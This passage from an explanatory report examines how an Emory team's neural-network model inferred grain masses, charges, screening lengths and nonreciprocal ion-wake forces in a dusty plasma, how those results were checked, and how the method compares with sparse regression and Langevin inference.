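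$$m_\gamma=\frac{\pi}{6}\,D\left(\frac{12.2\,P}{\gamma}\right)^3 .$$

A coefficient of 0.95 at 1 pascal corresponds to a particle size of 12.8 micrometres and a mass of about 1.65 nanograms. The table lists the formula's predicted coefficients for the three labelled sizes at the pressures of the five recordings.

| Labelled diameter (µm) | Mass (ng) | $\gamma$ at 0.75 Pa | $\gamma$ at 1.00 Pa | $\gamma$ at 1.20 Pa |
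|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8.00 | 0.40 | 1.14 | 1.53 | 1.83 |
| 9.46 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 1.29 | 1.55 |
| 12.8 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

Mass is a demanding test of the drag network because calculating it involves cubing the diameter, which magnifies any error in the drag. If the network's coefficient is 5% too low, the mass comes out 17% too high, and if it is 5% too high, the mass comes out 14% too low. For a grain moving at 38 mm/s with a coefficient of 0.95, a 5% error changes the predicted acceleration by only 1.8 mm/s², while the model's typical error at any one moment is about 30 mm/s². The drag estimate can therefore be accurate to 5% only if errors average out over thousands of moments.

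Errors in the formula matter just as much. If the pressure gauge reads 2% high, every mass in the recording comes out 6% too large. The constant 12.2 also depends on how argon atoms rebound from the plastic. In Epstein's theory, if the atoms bounced off like billiard balls instead of leaving the surface in random directions, the constant would be about 30% smaller, and the same measured drag would imply about a third of the mass.

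### Mass from the forces between grains

Two grains at the same height, here called 1 and 3, should push each other equally hard. This means that $m_1f_{13}=m_3f_{31}$, so the ratio of the masses is the inverse of the ratio of the reduced forces:

$$\frac{m_3}{m_1}=\frac{f_{13}}{f_{31}} .$$

In the 15-grain recording, the team compared a light grain, at an average height of 0.234 millimetres, with a heavier one at −0.053. It set both heights in the interaction network to 0.15 millimetres and calculated the force of each grain on the other at a range of separations. Multiplying the reduced force on the heavier grain by 2.6 made the two force curves match, so the heavier grain has about 2.6 times the mass of the lighter one.

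A single ratio relates the two force curves at all distances, which is useful evidence that they are right. The network could have produced curves whose ratio changed with distance, and some of the errors discussed earlier would have caused this. Suppose the true reduced forces on the two grains are 154 and 59 mm/s² at a separation of 0.5 millimetres, and 8.9 and 3.4 mm/s² at 1.2 millimetres. Both pairs have a ratio of 2.6. If a false spring-like repulsion of 1.1 mm/s² per millimetre of separation is added to each reduced force, the ratio hardly changes at 0.5 millimetres but falls to about 2.2 at 1.2 millimetres.

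The light grain floats with the lightest in the recording, so it probably comes from the batch labelled 8.00 micrometres and has a mass of 0.40 nanograms. With a mass ratio of 2.6, the heavier grain would then have a mass of 1.04 nanograms and a diameter of 11.0 micrometres, which fits none of the three labels. A grain from the 9.46-micrometre batch should give a ratio of about 1.65, and one from the 12.8-micrometre batch about 4.1. The heavier grain may be an outlier in its batch, or the ratio may be wrong, since the comparison uses a height 0.2 millimetres above that grain's average, where the network had little data. The drag coefficient can help to decide because it depends on diameter. At 0.75 pascals, it should be 0.83 per second for a diameter of 11.0 micrometres, 0.97 for 9.46 and 0.71 for 12.8.

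### Fitting every pair at once

To estimate the masses and charges of all the grains together, the team fitted the learned forces with the screened Coulomb formula. For two grains at equal height, it is

$$m_if_{ij}=m_jf_{ji}=\frac{q_iq_j}{4\pi\epsilon_0}\,\frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{1}{\rho}+\frac{1}{\lambda_{ij}}\right)e^{-\rho/\lambda_{ij}} .$$

Here $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the charges, $\rho$ is the horizontal separation, $\lambda_{ij}$ is the screening length for that pair, and $\epsilon_0$ is the constant that sets the strength of electric forces in empty space. At separations much smaller than the screening length, the formula becomes the inverse-square law. At larger separations, the exponential makes the force decrease faster.

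The program took the interaction network's output for every ordered pair of grains at separations from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres, with both grains at a height of 0.03 millimetres. It then looked for the charges, masses and screening lengths that minimised the total squared difference between these outputs and the formula. The 15 grains give 210 force curves to fit. A separate screening length for each pair would have required 105 parameters, so the team gave each grain its own length $\lambda_i$ and set $\lambda_{ij}=\sqrt{\lambda_i\lambda_j}$. Yu notes that this rule has no physical theory behind it and serves only to reduce the number of parameters. Each grain then has a charge, a mass and a screening length, for a total of 45 parameters.

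The fit also requires the mass ratios to be consistent with one another. If grain A has 2.6 times the mass of grain B, and grain C has 1.6 times the mass of grain A, then grain C must have about 4.2 times the mass of grain B. The interaction network doesn't impose this consistency, so a good fit to all the pairs is better evidence than a good fit to one pair.

The formula only approximates the learned forces. The plots show a systematic difference between the two, which the team attributes to the ion wakes. The fit depends mostly on close encounters, because it minimises squared differences without adjusting for the size of the force. For two light grains with 10,000 surplus electrons each and a screening length of 0.42 millimetres, the formula gives about 540 mm/s² at a separation of 0.3 millimetres and 9 mm/s² at 1.2 millimetres. A 10% error at 0.3 millimetres is therefore six times as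 large as the whole force at 1.2 millimetres. This means that good agreement between the masses is mainly evidence about short-range repulsion.

### What the maker's label contributes

The forces alone cannot determine the overall scale of the masses. If every charge is halved, the product of any two charges falls to a quarter, so dividing every mass by four keeps the accelerations the same. In general, multiplying every charge by $c$ and every mass by $c^2$ leaves the fit unchanged.

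The team removed this freedom by requiring the heaviest group of grains to have an average mass of 1.65 nanograms, the value for the manufacturer's labelled diameter of 12.8 micrometres. The labelled spread of 0.32 micrometres corresponds to about 7% in mass. If the true average mass were 7% higher, all the masses inferred from the interactions would be 7% too low and all the charges about 3.5% too low.

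For the heaviest grains, the average mass from the interactions is therefore correct by construction. Agreement there shows that the drag network, the pressure reading and Epstein's formula together reproduce the maker's value. For the lighter grains, agreement also tests the mass ratios. By the maker's labels, the five 8.00-micrometre grains in the 15-grain recording should have masses near 0.40 nanograms, and the five 9.46-micrometre grains in the 18-grain recording should have masses near 0.66 nanograms. Each group forms a cluster in the team's results. The test is whether each cluster lies at the right mass, since clustering alone is weak evidence when the networks almost automatically give similar masses to grains with similar average heights.

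### How strong is the agreement?

Yu and colleagues plotted the two estimates of each grain's mass against each other for all 65 grains in the five recordings and found excellent agreement. Yu, Burton and colleagues wrote in an early conference abstract, *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*, that the model "validates itself" in this way.

The result is good evidence that the drag network learned drag. Drag barely affects the fit score, and training does not reward the drag network for agreeing with the interaction network. If the environmental network had accounted for part of the drag, making the drag coefficients 20% too low, the masses would have been almost double their correct values. Even a match within 50% would require coefficients within about 15% of the correct values.

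But the 65 points are not independent tests. Both networks identify a grain only by its average height over the recording, which serves as its size identifier. Within one recording, each method therefore gives a smooth curve of mass against average height, so the comparison is between two curves rather than 15 separate pairs of measurements. A few numbers may be enough to describe each curve.

Because the two mass estimates share an identifier, some mistakes would also affect both. If the tracking program swapped a light grain and a heavy one, both networks would receive the wrong identifiers, and the two estimates could agree on a false value. A grain that floats at an unusual height for its size, perhaps because of a different density, would cause the same problem.

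The interaction estimate also assumes that two grains at the same height exert equal and opposite forces on each other. One of the team's plots shows this for two light grains whose average heights differ by only 0.002 millimetres. But the network's structure guarantees nearly equal forces for such a similar pair, so only pairs of unlike grains can test the assumption.

Even for those pairs, the test is incomplete because the mass ratio is unknown beforehand. If one grain pushed another 20% harder than the other pushed back at every distance, the difference would appear in the fit as a 20% change in the mass ratio. It would show up only as a disagreement with the masses from drag. Ion wakes could produce unequal forces at equal height if a large grain's wake were stronger relative to its charge, or farther below it, than a small grain's. That imbalance would probably vary with distance, because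 a wake below its grain pulls a very close neighbour mainly downwards, and so the two curves would no longer match.

The environmental force was not checked against a second estimate. If the other two forces are right, it must be nearly right too, because the sum of the three fits the data. But the mass comparison is not sensitive enough to rule out every error. If the model slightly overestimated the trap's strength and offset this with a weak false repulsion at long range, neither mass estimate would change much.

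### Why the masses do not confirm the charges

Yu and colleagues go further and argue that the agreement between the masses suggests the strength of the Coulomb repulsion is also right, and therefore the charges. This doesn't follow directly. The masses come from the ratio of two reduced forces, and the charges cancel from it:

$$\frac{f_{ij}}{f_{ji}}=\frac{q_iq_j/m_i}{q_iq_j/m_j}=\frac{m_j}{m_i}.$$

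If the network underestimated both forces in every pair by 15%, the mass ratios would stay the same, but the charges would be about 8% too low. An error that affected large grains more than small ones could also leave the masses unchanged while changing how charge appears to depend on size.

If every measured horizontal distance were 2% too long, as in the earlier calibration example, the drag coefficients and mass ratios would not change. But the strength of the Coulomb repulsion has units that include length cubed, so it would be about 6% too high, and the charges would be about 3% too high.

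Yu's dissertation describes another check that does involve the charges. It uses the vertical bobbing of the grains, whose frequency the team can measure directly from the tracks. At a grain's average height, the upward electric force balances its weight. The force weakens with height, which pulls the grain back when it rises or falls, and the bobbing frequency depends on how quickly it weakens. Taking the charge $q_i$ and the vertical field $E$ as positive sizes,

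$$m_ig=E\,q_i,\qquad m_i\omega_i^2=-\frac{d(E\,q_i)}{dz},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\omega_i$ is the bobbing frequency multiplied by $2\pi$.

The first equation gives the field at each grain's average height, using the grain's fitted mass and charge. Grains of different sizes float at different heights, so together they show how the field changes through the sheath. The second equation gives the slope of the field at each of these points. It also uses the rate at which a grain's charge changes with height. Yu obtained this rate by repeating the fit at many heights, each time using only grains that regularly visited that height. He estimates that changing the selection of grains could cause errors of up to 5% in the charges.

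The calculated slopes should join up with the change in field from one grain to the next, and Yu reports that they do. Dividing the second equation by the first shows what the check adds:

$$\frac{\omega_i^2}{g}=-\frac{1}{E}\frac{dE}{dz}-\frac{1}{q_i}\frac{dq_i}{dz}.$$

The masses no longer appear in the equation. For a grain that bobs 25 times a second, the left-hand side is about 2.5 per millimetre, so the electric force falls by about a quarter over a tenth of a millimetre. If the charge falls by 10% over that distance, the field must fall by about 15%. The ratio of mass to charge must vary between grains to match this slope, so a wrong relationship between charge and size could show up as a mismatch.

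The bobbing frequency is a useful addition because the networks were not trained on vertical accelerations, but the rest of the calculation uses the same interaction network and size identifiers as before. The check is also unaffected by the overall scale of the charges and masses, because halving every charge and quartering every mass would halve both the field and its slope, and the points would still be consistent with one another. The equations also leave out any downward push from the ion stream, which would make the true electric force larger than the grain's weight.

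In earlier work on one grain, the Emory physicists could test the restoring force more directly. They knocked the grain away from its resting point and used its return to measure the force's strength independently. For the many-grain model, Yu instead relied on agreement between different estimates.

### A simulation with known forces

The team also tested its method on a simulated plasma, where it knew the right answers. The simulation contained 15 spheres with diameters drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 10 micrometres and a standard deviation of 1 micrometre. Besides the lopsided trap and swirling force described earlier, it included Epstein drag and small random kicks that kept the grains bobbing. The team took some settings from measured oscillation frequencies and chose others to make the motion resemble that in the experiments.

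At a given height, each grain's charge was proportional to its diameter, as standard charging theory predicts. A 10-micrometre grain carried about 17,000 surplus electrons at the reference height, and its charge increased by a tenth for every 0.1 millimetres it sank. The team represented the ion wake as a diffuse positive charge, half as large as the grain's own, at a fixed distance below the grain. All interactions had a screening length of 0.8 millimetres. The team then added random tracking errors and trained the networks as usual.

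| Quantity | Value in the simulation | Value the method recovered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total horizontal acceleration | Known | R² of 0.9989 |
| Force between grains | Known | Within 10% of the true force |
| Exponent $p$ in charge ∝ mass$^p$ | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Repulsion strength $q_1q_2/4\pi\epsilon_0m_1$ for two light grains (mm³/s²) | 103 | 89 |
| Charge of each grain | Known | 5 to 10% too low |
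| Screening length (mm) | 0.80 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

Both mass estimates were close to the true masses. The estimated repulsion strength for the two light grains was 14% too low, which corresponds to an error of about 7% in the charges. The simulation therefore confirms that the method can estimate the masses accurately even when its charge estimates are slightly off.

The largest error is in the screening length, and it comes mainly from the formula fitted to the learned force, not from the network. The wake's positive charge cancels more of the grain's repulsion at long range than at short range, so the combined force fades faster with distance than the repulsion alone. A formula that omits the wake can match this faster decay only with a shorter screening length. The learned force can therefore be accurate to within 10% even though the fitted screening length is 35% too short.

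These results make it unlikely that the method created the unexpected patterns in the experiments. The simulated grains all had the same true screening length, and the fitted lengths were 0.48 millimetres for a pair of small grains and 0.52 for a pair of large ones, a difference of 8%. In the 15-grain experiment, the lengths differed by almost a factor of three. The error in the charge exponent was also small. Between the lightest and heaviest grains that the team compared (0.44 and 1.45 nanograms), an exponent of 0.31 instead of 0.33 changes the ratio of their charges by only 3%. By contrast, the exponent of 0.74 that Yu and colleagues reported in their conference abstract is more than twice the standard value.

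The simulation was an easier problem than the experiments. The model left 0.11% of the squared acceleration unexplained in the simulation, compared with 0.37% to 0.88% in the recordings. The errors in the forces and charges inferred from the experiments may therefore be larger than those in the table. The simulated tracking errors followed a simple bell curve, whereas Yu's earlier simulations of one and two grains included pixel-locking, irregular noise and slow drift in the experimental conditions.

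The simulation also followed most of the rules built into the networks. Its forces added up pair by pair, its drag was proportional to speed, and each wake lay exactly below its grain. It therefore cannot show what would happen if a third grain altered the force between two others, or if a wake drifted sideways.

Every simulated wake also had a charge in fixed proportion to its grain's charge and sat at the same distance below the grain. Forces between simulated grains at equal height were therefore exactly equal and opposite, whatever the grains' sizes, so the simulation could not test that assumption either. Simulating wakes whose relative strength or position varied with grain size would show how much such differences alter the inferred masses and charges.

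## What did the learned forces show about dusty plasma?

None of the interaction network's 2,337 weights has a physical meaning on its own, so to see a force law the physicists run the trained network many times and plot the results. They choose two grains, which fixes the size identifiers, and a height for each. Then they vary the horizontal separation in small steps and divide each output by the separation:

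$$f_{ij}(\rho)=\frac{g(\rho,z_i,z_j,s_i,s_j)}{\rho}.$$

The results form a curve of reduced force against distance, with each point averaged over the ten trained models. The physicists can also keep the separation fixed and vary the heights.

Experimenters cannot hold two floating grains at chosen heights in the chamber and slide one towards the other. But the network computes a force for any inputs, including arrangements that never occurred in the recording, so the reliability of a force curve depends on the data near it.

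### Unequal forces between two grains

For their main example, Yu and colleagues took two light grains from the 15-grain recording and set one at a height of 0.15 millimetres and the other at 0.30. At the shortest separation, the push on the upper grain is about twice that on the lower one. The difference is clear at separations below 0.6 millimetres. The grains' masses cannot explain it because they are nearly identical.

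When the lower grain is at a height of 0.05 millimetres and the upper grain is at 0.35, the force on the lower grain becomes attractive, while the lower grain still pushes the upper one away. Both heights differ from the grains' average by no more than about one and a half times their typical vertical movement, so the network had data there. The exact strength of the force is less certain than its direction because the averaging window removes most of the effect of fast bobbing.

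Theorists had predicted this pattern, and experimenters had seen it. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from 1999 and 2003, and credits the 2025 study with extracting how the mismatch depends on the grains' separation. Existing formulas did not give this dependence. *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma from simulation data* (Howe, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that adds a term for the ion flow to the screened repulsion. That term has the same value above a grain as below it, so it cannot describe a wake on only one side.

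A simple wake model gives a mismatch of about the right size between the forces on two grains. Shu and colleagues simulate a wake as a positive charge 0.135 millimetres below its grain, with a screening length of 0.45 millimetres. If the wake is a single point with 40% of the grain's charge, and one grain floats 0.15 millimetres above the other, the push on the upper grain is 1.9 times the push on the lower one at a horizontal separation of 0.3 millimetres, 1.5 times at 0.4 and 1.3 times at 0.6. If the height difference is 0.30 millimetres and the separation is 0.3, the push on the lower grain is a fifth of the push on the upper one. Raising the wake's charge to half the grain's then makes the force on the lower grain slightly attractive.

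These ratios are this report's estimates, and they ignore changes in charge with height. They show that the learned curves fit the usual picture of ion wakes, but they aren't an independent confirmation, because the wake settings come from a simulation that Burton helped run.

### The edge of the sheath

Yu and colleagues also used the two light grains to examine the plasma. In the model, they kept the grains level with each other and 0.5 millimetres apart, and moved the pair up and down. The force hardly changes higher up, but farther down it more than doubles over 0.2 millimetres. They interpret the height where this increase starts as the boundary between the plasma sheath and the main body of the plasma, where conditions should be nearly uniform.

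The researchers attribute the rise in force mostly to charge. The repulsion between two similar grains is proportional to the square of their charge, so doubling the force requires about 41% more charge on each if nothing else changes. But the fitted screening length also falls, from more than 1.2 millimetres above the boundary to smaller values below it. If it fell from 1.2 to 0.42 millimetres, the force at this separation would drop by nearly 30% for the same charge, so the charge would have to rise by about two-thirds to double the force.

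This is one of the firmer results because it compares a pair of grains with itself, with the same masses and size identifiers, so an error in the masses would not change it. The force also rises much more steeply than in the team's test simulation, where the increase in charge would raise it by only about 44% over 0.2 millimetres.

The charge cannot keep rising all the way to the electrode. According to *Horizontal component of the ion drag force in a plasma sheath* (2026), the deep sheath has too few electrons to keep the grains negative enough. The Emory curve therefore describes a thin layer near the top of the sheath.

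### How unequal forces melt a cluster

Shu and colleagues looked for the effects of ion wakes and height-dependent charge in a different kind of experiment, using clusters of 2, 3, 7 and 18 nearly identical grains in the same kind of chamber. Each cluster spent most of its time as a rotating crystal. Every few tens of seconds, without any external shaking, the grains suddenly began to move violently and swap places. Drag then slowed them until the crystal formed again.

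In the three-grain cluster, the grains moved in and out together 7.42 times a second, a motion called the breathing mode. The cluster as a whole bobbed up and down 14.57 times a second, almost exactly twice as often. Each time the cluster sinks, the grains gain charge and repel each other more strongly. At this frequency, the repulsion changes at the right moments to amplify the breathing, much as a child can drive a swing by standing and squatting twice in each cycle.

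Ion wakes add a second effect. When two grains at the same height approach each other, each is attracted to the wake below the other. The horizontal forces are still equal and opposite, but both grains are also pulled downward, with no matching upward pull on the other grain. Each contraction therefore pushes the cluster downward, with energy supplied by the ion stream.

Shu and colleagues describe the combined effect with two equations, in which $x_1$ stands for the breathing and $x_2$ for the vertical motion:

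$$\ddot x_1+\gamma\dot x_1+\omega_1^2(1+\varepsilon x_2)x_1=0,$$

$$\ddot x_2+\gamma\dot x_2+\omega_2^2x_2=a\cos(\omega_2t)+f_1x_1+f_2x_1^2 .$$

$\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the natural frequencies, and $\gamma$ is the drag coefficient. The constant $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly height affects the breathing frequency, and the cosine term represents disturbances in the plasma. The last two terms describe the wake force. If they are zero, the disturbances alone set the size of the vertical motion, and the breathing grows at a fixed rate or dies away.

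With wakes, the $x_1^2$ term varies at twice the breathing frequency, so it drives the vertical bobbing near the bobbing's natural frequency. Larger breathing then causes larger bobbing, which makes the breathing grow faster. In an approximate solution, the extra growth rate is proportional to the square of the breathing amplitude.

The theory can be tested because the $x_1$ term should make the cluster bob weakly at the breathing frequency, which is about half its normal bobbing rate. Shu and colleagues found this extra frequency in the recordings of 2, 3 and 7 grains. It also appeared in simulations with wakes but not in those without them. Simulated clusters could melt without wakes, but only with more random noise than is realistic.

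This is useful support for the wake forces because the extra frequency comes directly from the grains' tracks, without a neural network. It doesn't check the learned curve in detail, since the simulation agrees with the experiment only qualitatively. Wakes are also not the only cause of melting. The 18-grain cluster also melted, though less violently, without the extra frequency in its vertical motion. Its inner and outer grains moved in opposite directions, so they did not all approach one another at once.

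### Does the screening length depend on grain size?

In standard theory, the screening length is a property of the plasma, so large and small grains in the same place should have the same one. In the sheath, the ions move too fast to gather around a grain, so the electrons do most of the screening. *Horizontal component of the ion drag force in a plasma sheath* also assumes this. For the Emory plasma, electron screening gives a length of 1 to 2 millimetres.

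The fitted lengths are shorter and differ between pairs. With both grains at a height of 0.15 millimetres, Yu and colleagues found a length of 0.42 millimetres for two light grains and 0.48 millimetres for a light grain and a heavier one. At 0.03 millimetres, the height they used to compare all the grains, the lengths varied by almost a factor of three and were greater for larger grains.

A difference of this size greatly changes the force between distant grains. If the screening length is 0.42 millimetres, the force falls by a factor of about 61 as the separation grows from 0.3 to 1.2 millimetres. If the screening length is three times as long, the force falls by a factor of about 21.

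Yu and colleagues caution against taking the fitted length as a direct measurement of screening, because the ion wake also shortens it. The amount of shortening depends on the wake's strength and extent. If these vary with grain size, the fitted length does too, even if the electrons screen every grain in the same way.

The measurements indicate that the combined force of a grain and its wake declines with distance at different rates for grains of different sizes. This doesn't refute the standard theory of screening, which describes a grain without a wake. Emory University's account therefore oversimplifies the result by presenting the idea that the rate doesn't depend on grain size as a mistaken theory that the study corrected.

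The variation itself is probably real. The team's test simulation, where every wake had the same strength relative to its grain, produced hardly any variation. The false long-range repulsion estimated earlier would increase a fitted value by roughly a tenth, far too little to explain a threefold difference. Carstensen, Greiner and Piel had already reported in 2010 that the screening length increased with grain size in experiments on small vibrations. The Emory study extends that finding to grains moving over much larger distances and compares different sizes at the same height.

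### Does charge increase in proportion to diameter?

The most surprising result concerns how much charge grains of different sizes carry. The usual prediction comes from orbital-motion-limited (OML) theory, the standard theory of grain charging, which assumes that ions reach a grain without colliding with gas atoms on the way. At a given voltage, the electron and ion currents to a grain are both proportional to its surface area, so they balance at the same voltage for grains of every size. For a sphere of diameter $d$ at voltage $V$, the charge is

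$$q=2\pi\epsilon_0dV .$$

Mass is proportional to $d^3$, so if $V$ is the same for all grains,

$$q\propto d\propto m^{1/3}.$$

Yu and colleagues print the first relation with charge and voltage swapped, but their simulation uses the correct version. An 8-micrometre grain with 10,000 surplus electrons has a voltage of about −3.6 volts. A 16-micrometre grain in the same place should have the same voltage but 20,000 surplus electrons.

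To test this, the team plotted grain charge against mass for each recording and fitted a power law, $q\propto m^p$. The exponent $p$ ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure. Because mass is proportional to the cube of diameter, doubling a grain's diameter would multiply its charge by between 1.9 and 5.3, instead of by 2.

The grains in the experiment cover a smaller range of sizes. The standard theory predicts that a grain labelled 12.8 micrometres has 1.6 times the charge of one labelled 8.00 micrometres. An exponent of 0.30 gives a ratio of 1.5, and an exponent of 0.80 gives 3.1. In the second case, the larger grain's voltage would have to be nearly twice the smaller one's, even though both are in the same plasma.

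The lowest exponent, which is close to one-third and comes from the recording at 0.75 pascals, is therefore unsurprising. The conflict with theory arises at higher pressures. The trend rests on five recordings, one at 0.75 pascals, three at 1.00 and one at 1.20. The highest and lowest exponents each depend on a single recording.

The grains' vertical movement also changed with pressure, and was largest at the lowest pressure and smallest at the highest. The exponent therefore rises as the vertical movement shrinks, and less movement makes it harder for the network to separate the effect of height from the effect of size. Heavy grains float lower, where every grain carries more charge. If the network attributed some of this extra charge to size, the exponent would come out too high.

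A rough calculation shows that this error could be large. Suppose a grain with 2.5 times the mass of another floats 0.2 millimetres lower and has 41% more charge because of its height alone. If the network attributed all of that extra charge to size, a true exponent of one-third would appear as about 0.7. Comparing the two mass estimates would not reveal the error, because it does not test the charges.

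This worst case is this report's own calculation, and there is no direct evidence that it happened. Yu's separate check using the grains' bobbing frequencies gives some protection against it. A stronger test would be to simulate grains with only 0.033 millimetres of vertical movement, as in the recording at 1.20 pascals, and see whether the method still recovers an exponent near one-third when the grains rarely reach one another's heights.

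Known physics doesn't explain the trend either. Ions collide with gas atoms more often at higher pressure, but these collisions should push the exponent below one-third, whereas the measured exponents go above it. An ion that loses energy in a collision near a grain is more likely to fall onto it and cancel some of the grain's negative charge. Large grains capture ions from farther away, so they should lose more charge this way.

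The ion wakes might also affect the inferred charges. Yu and colleagues argue that the wake's effect becomes negligible as two grains get very close, but their fit starts at a separation of 0.3 millimetres, where the wake cancels about 30% of the horizontal repulsion in the simple wake model used earlier. A shorter fitted screening length absorbs some of this effect, and in the team's test simulation the inferred charges were only 5 to 10% too low. Wakes could produce an exponent of 0.80 only if they distorted the inferred charges of small and large grains very differently.

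Nemenman told Emory University that the relationship between charge and size depends on the plasma's density and temperature. This is plausible, but Yu and colleagues plotted the exponent only against gas pressure. To show that density or temperature is responsible, researchers would have to measure both in each recording and vary them separately.

### Are these new physical laws?

The network supplied only curves of force against distance, height and size, although Emory University describes the work as one of relatively few cases of using AI "to discover new physical laws governing the natural world". Neither charge nor screening length appears in the network. The physicists introduced both when they chose the screened Coulomb formula and fitted it to the curves. They noticed that one screening length did not fit every pair, chose a power law to relate charge to mass, and compared its exponent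 with the standard theory.

The mismatch would have been very hard to see without the curves. Large and small grains normally float at different heights, so methods that study vibrations around each grain's resting point compare them in different plasma conditions. The network could estimate their forces at the same height.

"Law" also suggests a rule that holds beyond the recordings used to find it. In their conference abstract, Yu and colleagues announced "a new scaling law" with an exponent of 0.74. Their later paper instead gives a range from 0.30 to 0.80, and no formula yet predicts the exponent for a new plasma. The learned force curves likewise apply to particular recordings. More accurately, the team measured force laws in five plasmas and found patterns that theory does not yet explain. Yu and colleagues call the results "seeds for new directions of research in dusty plasma physics".

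Nemenman said in Emory University's July 2025 announcement that there were "very few examples" of an AI system directly finding something fundamentally new. That assessment is now out of date. According to the announcement, human experts had to design the network and interpret its results.

Other physicists have begun to cite the findings, but they haven't settled how charge and screening length depend on a grain's size. Howe and colleagues describe the Emory method as a way to obtain screening lengths, masses and charges from an experiment, but their study uses simulated pairs of grains. *Horizontal component of the ion drag force in a plasma sheath* still uses OML theory to calculate a grain's charge, and obtains about 30,000 surplus electrons. Burton's own group used nearly identical grains in the melting experiments and a single screening length in the simulations, so that work doesn't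 test how either charge or screening length varies with size.

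## How does the method compare with other ways of learning forces, and where else could it work?

Before building the three networks, the Emory group inferred forces by first choosing a formula. In *Extracting Forces from Noisy Dynamics in Dusty Plasmas*, Yu, Cho and Burton described the motion of one grain near its resting point with six numbers: the drag coefficient, the trap's average frequency, how lopsided the trap is and in which direction, the strength of a swirling force, and a measure of how often unusually large random kicks occur. They simulated tracks with known values of all six, adding the drift and pixel-locking found in real tracks. A program then learned to recover the numbers from more than 100 statistical features of each track. With two grains, the method also gave their charge and screening length.

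Unlike the newer network, this approach works when the grains barely move. The grains in these recordings strayed only about 0.05 millimetres. But the approach assumes that the force fits its formula. If the true force includes an effect that the formula leaves out, the program still returns six numbers, and the missing effect distorts them.

### Choosing terms from a library

Sparse regression leaves part of the choice of formula to the computer. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced the best-known version, SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics), in 2016. The user supplies a library of candidate terms $\phi_k$, and the computer looks for the few it needs:

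$$\ddot x=\sum_k c_k\,\phi_k(x,\dot x).$$

It fits all the coefficients $c_k$ by least squares, sets the smallest to zero, refits the rest, and repeats until every remaining coefficient is above a chosen threshold. The result is a short formula that a physicist can compare with theory.

Yu argues that the method earned its reputation on easy cases. Its main example is the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. Each term in them is a variable or a product of two variables, so a standard library of candidate terms already includes all of them. The force between two grains with ion wakes may not be a short sum of familiar terms.

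Howe and colleagues tested the method on two identical simulated grains with screened repulsion. With the separation $r$ in units of the screening length, the computer had to find

$$\ddot r=A\left(\frac{e^{-r}}{r}+\frac{e^{-r}}{r^2}\right).$$

They generated 200 trajectories, 150 for fitting and 50 for testing. The library contained the two correct terms, similar terms with higher powers of $r$, and deliberately unphysical terms that depended on speed. With random errors of a tenth of a screening length, the version that differentiates the data found only one of the two correct terms, with a coefficient of $0.586A$ instead of $A$, and added a false term proportional to speed. The weak form, which the Emory team also uses, found both, with coefficients of $0.967A$ and $0.962A$. It could recover the equation with errors of up to a fifth of a screening length, though sometimes with small extra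 terms.

That tolerance is encouraging, since the Emory team's assumed tracking error of 0.005 millimetres is only about 1% of a 0.42-millimetre screening length. The library is a bigger obstacle. The regression adjusts only the multipliers in front of the terms, so it cannot fit a screening length inside an exponential. Howe and colleagues supplied the correct length in advance by using it as their unit of distance. In the 15-grain recording, where the fitted lengths vary almost threefold, the library would need versions of each term for many different lengths. These versions would be so similar that it would be hard to tell which ones belong in the equation, and Howe and colleagues had some of this trouble even with a single length.

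Howe and colleagues also compared 100 fitted models and found no correlation between how well a model predicted the test data and how close its coefficients were to the true ones. Scores such as the Emory team's R² may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model's coefficients are accurate. The comparison may exaggerate the problem, though, because Howe and colleagues calculated the test values by differentiating noisy data, so noise probably made up much of the prediction error.

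Their study leaves out wakes, unequal forces and groups of more than two grains. A conference talk, *Sparse identification of interaction potential from molecular dynamics simulations of dust*, also relies on simulated grains. Sparse regression is faster than training a neural network and gives a formula directly, but it has not yet succeeded on data as difficult as the Emory recordings.

### Separating forces from random kicks

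Many particles move partly at random. The underdamped Langevin equation describes such motion by adding random kicks to Newton's second law:

$$\dot v=F(x,v)+\sigma(x,v)\,\xi(t).$$

Here $F$ is the force divided by the mass, $\xi$ is random noise, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise, which may vary with position and velocity. Brückner, Ronceray and Broedersz (2020) developed a way to estimate $F$ and $\sigma$ from tracks with measurement errors in *Inferring the dynamics of underdamped stochastic systems*. They used it on recordings of single migrating cells and on simulated flocks.

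The Emory model has no random term, and this can matter a great deal. Suppose a particle jiggles in a bowl-shaped trap, with drag and random kicks in balance. A recording of it played backwards looks statistically the same. Playing it backwards reverses the velocity $v$ but not the acceleration $a$ or the trap's force $f$, so the products $va$ and $vf$ average to zero. An ordinary least-squares fit of the Emory equation would then give a drag coefficient of

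$$\gamma_{\text{fit}}=\frac{\langle vf\rangle-\langle va\rangle}{\langle v^2\rangle}=0,$$

however strong the real drag was. The weak form would not help, because its averaging window is the same forwards and backwards. In energy terms, the kicks put back what drag takes out, and a model without kicks finds no loss to explain.

The Emory grains avoid this problem because the swirling ions drive them much harder than random collisions with gas atoms do. At room temperature, those collisions alone would give a 0.40-nanogram grain a typical speed of about 0.1 millimetres per second in each direction, compared with tens of millimetres per second in the experiment. But the calculation shows why the same program cannot be used on tracks of jiggling particles without changes.

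In *Learning the dynamics of cell-cell interactions in confined cell migration*, Brückner, Arlt and colleagues (2020) applied Langevin inference to pairs of cells. They used one set of mathematical functions for the motion of a single cell and another for the interaction, much as the Emory team used separate networks. They say the method needs tracks long enough for the number of unknown coefficients, frequent enough measurements, and position errors smaller than a typical step. The Emory recordings easily meet the last requirement, since a circling grain moves much farther between sweeps than the likely tracking error. But Yu and colleagues say the method is for identical particles, so it would have to be extended to handle their mixture of sizes.

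### Is the Emory method the only one that treats particles as individuals?

A graph neural network represents particles as points and their interactions as links between them. One network calculates the effect along every link, and the program adds up the effects on each particle. The Emory model has much the same structure, with separate terms for the surroundings and drag.

According to Yu and colleagues, Ruiz-Garcia and colleagues (2024) showed that graph networks can learn forces from experimental data if one assumes all the particles are identical and calculates an average force. Yu and colleagues contrast this with their own model and write that they know of no other force-inference technique "capable of treating particles as individuals".

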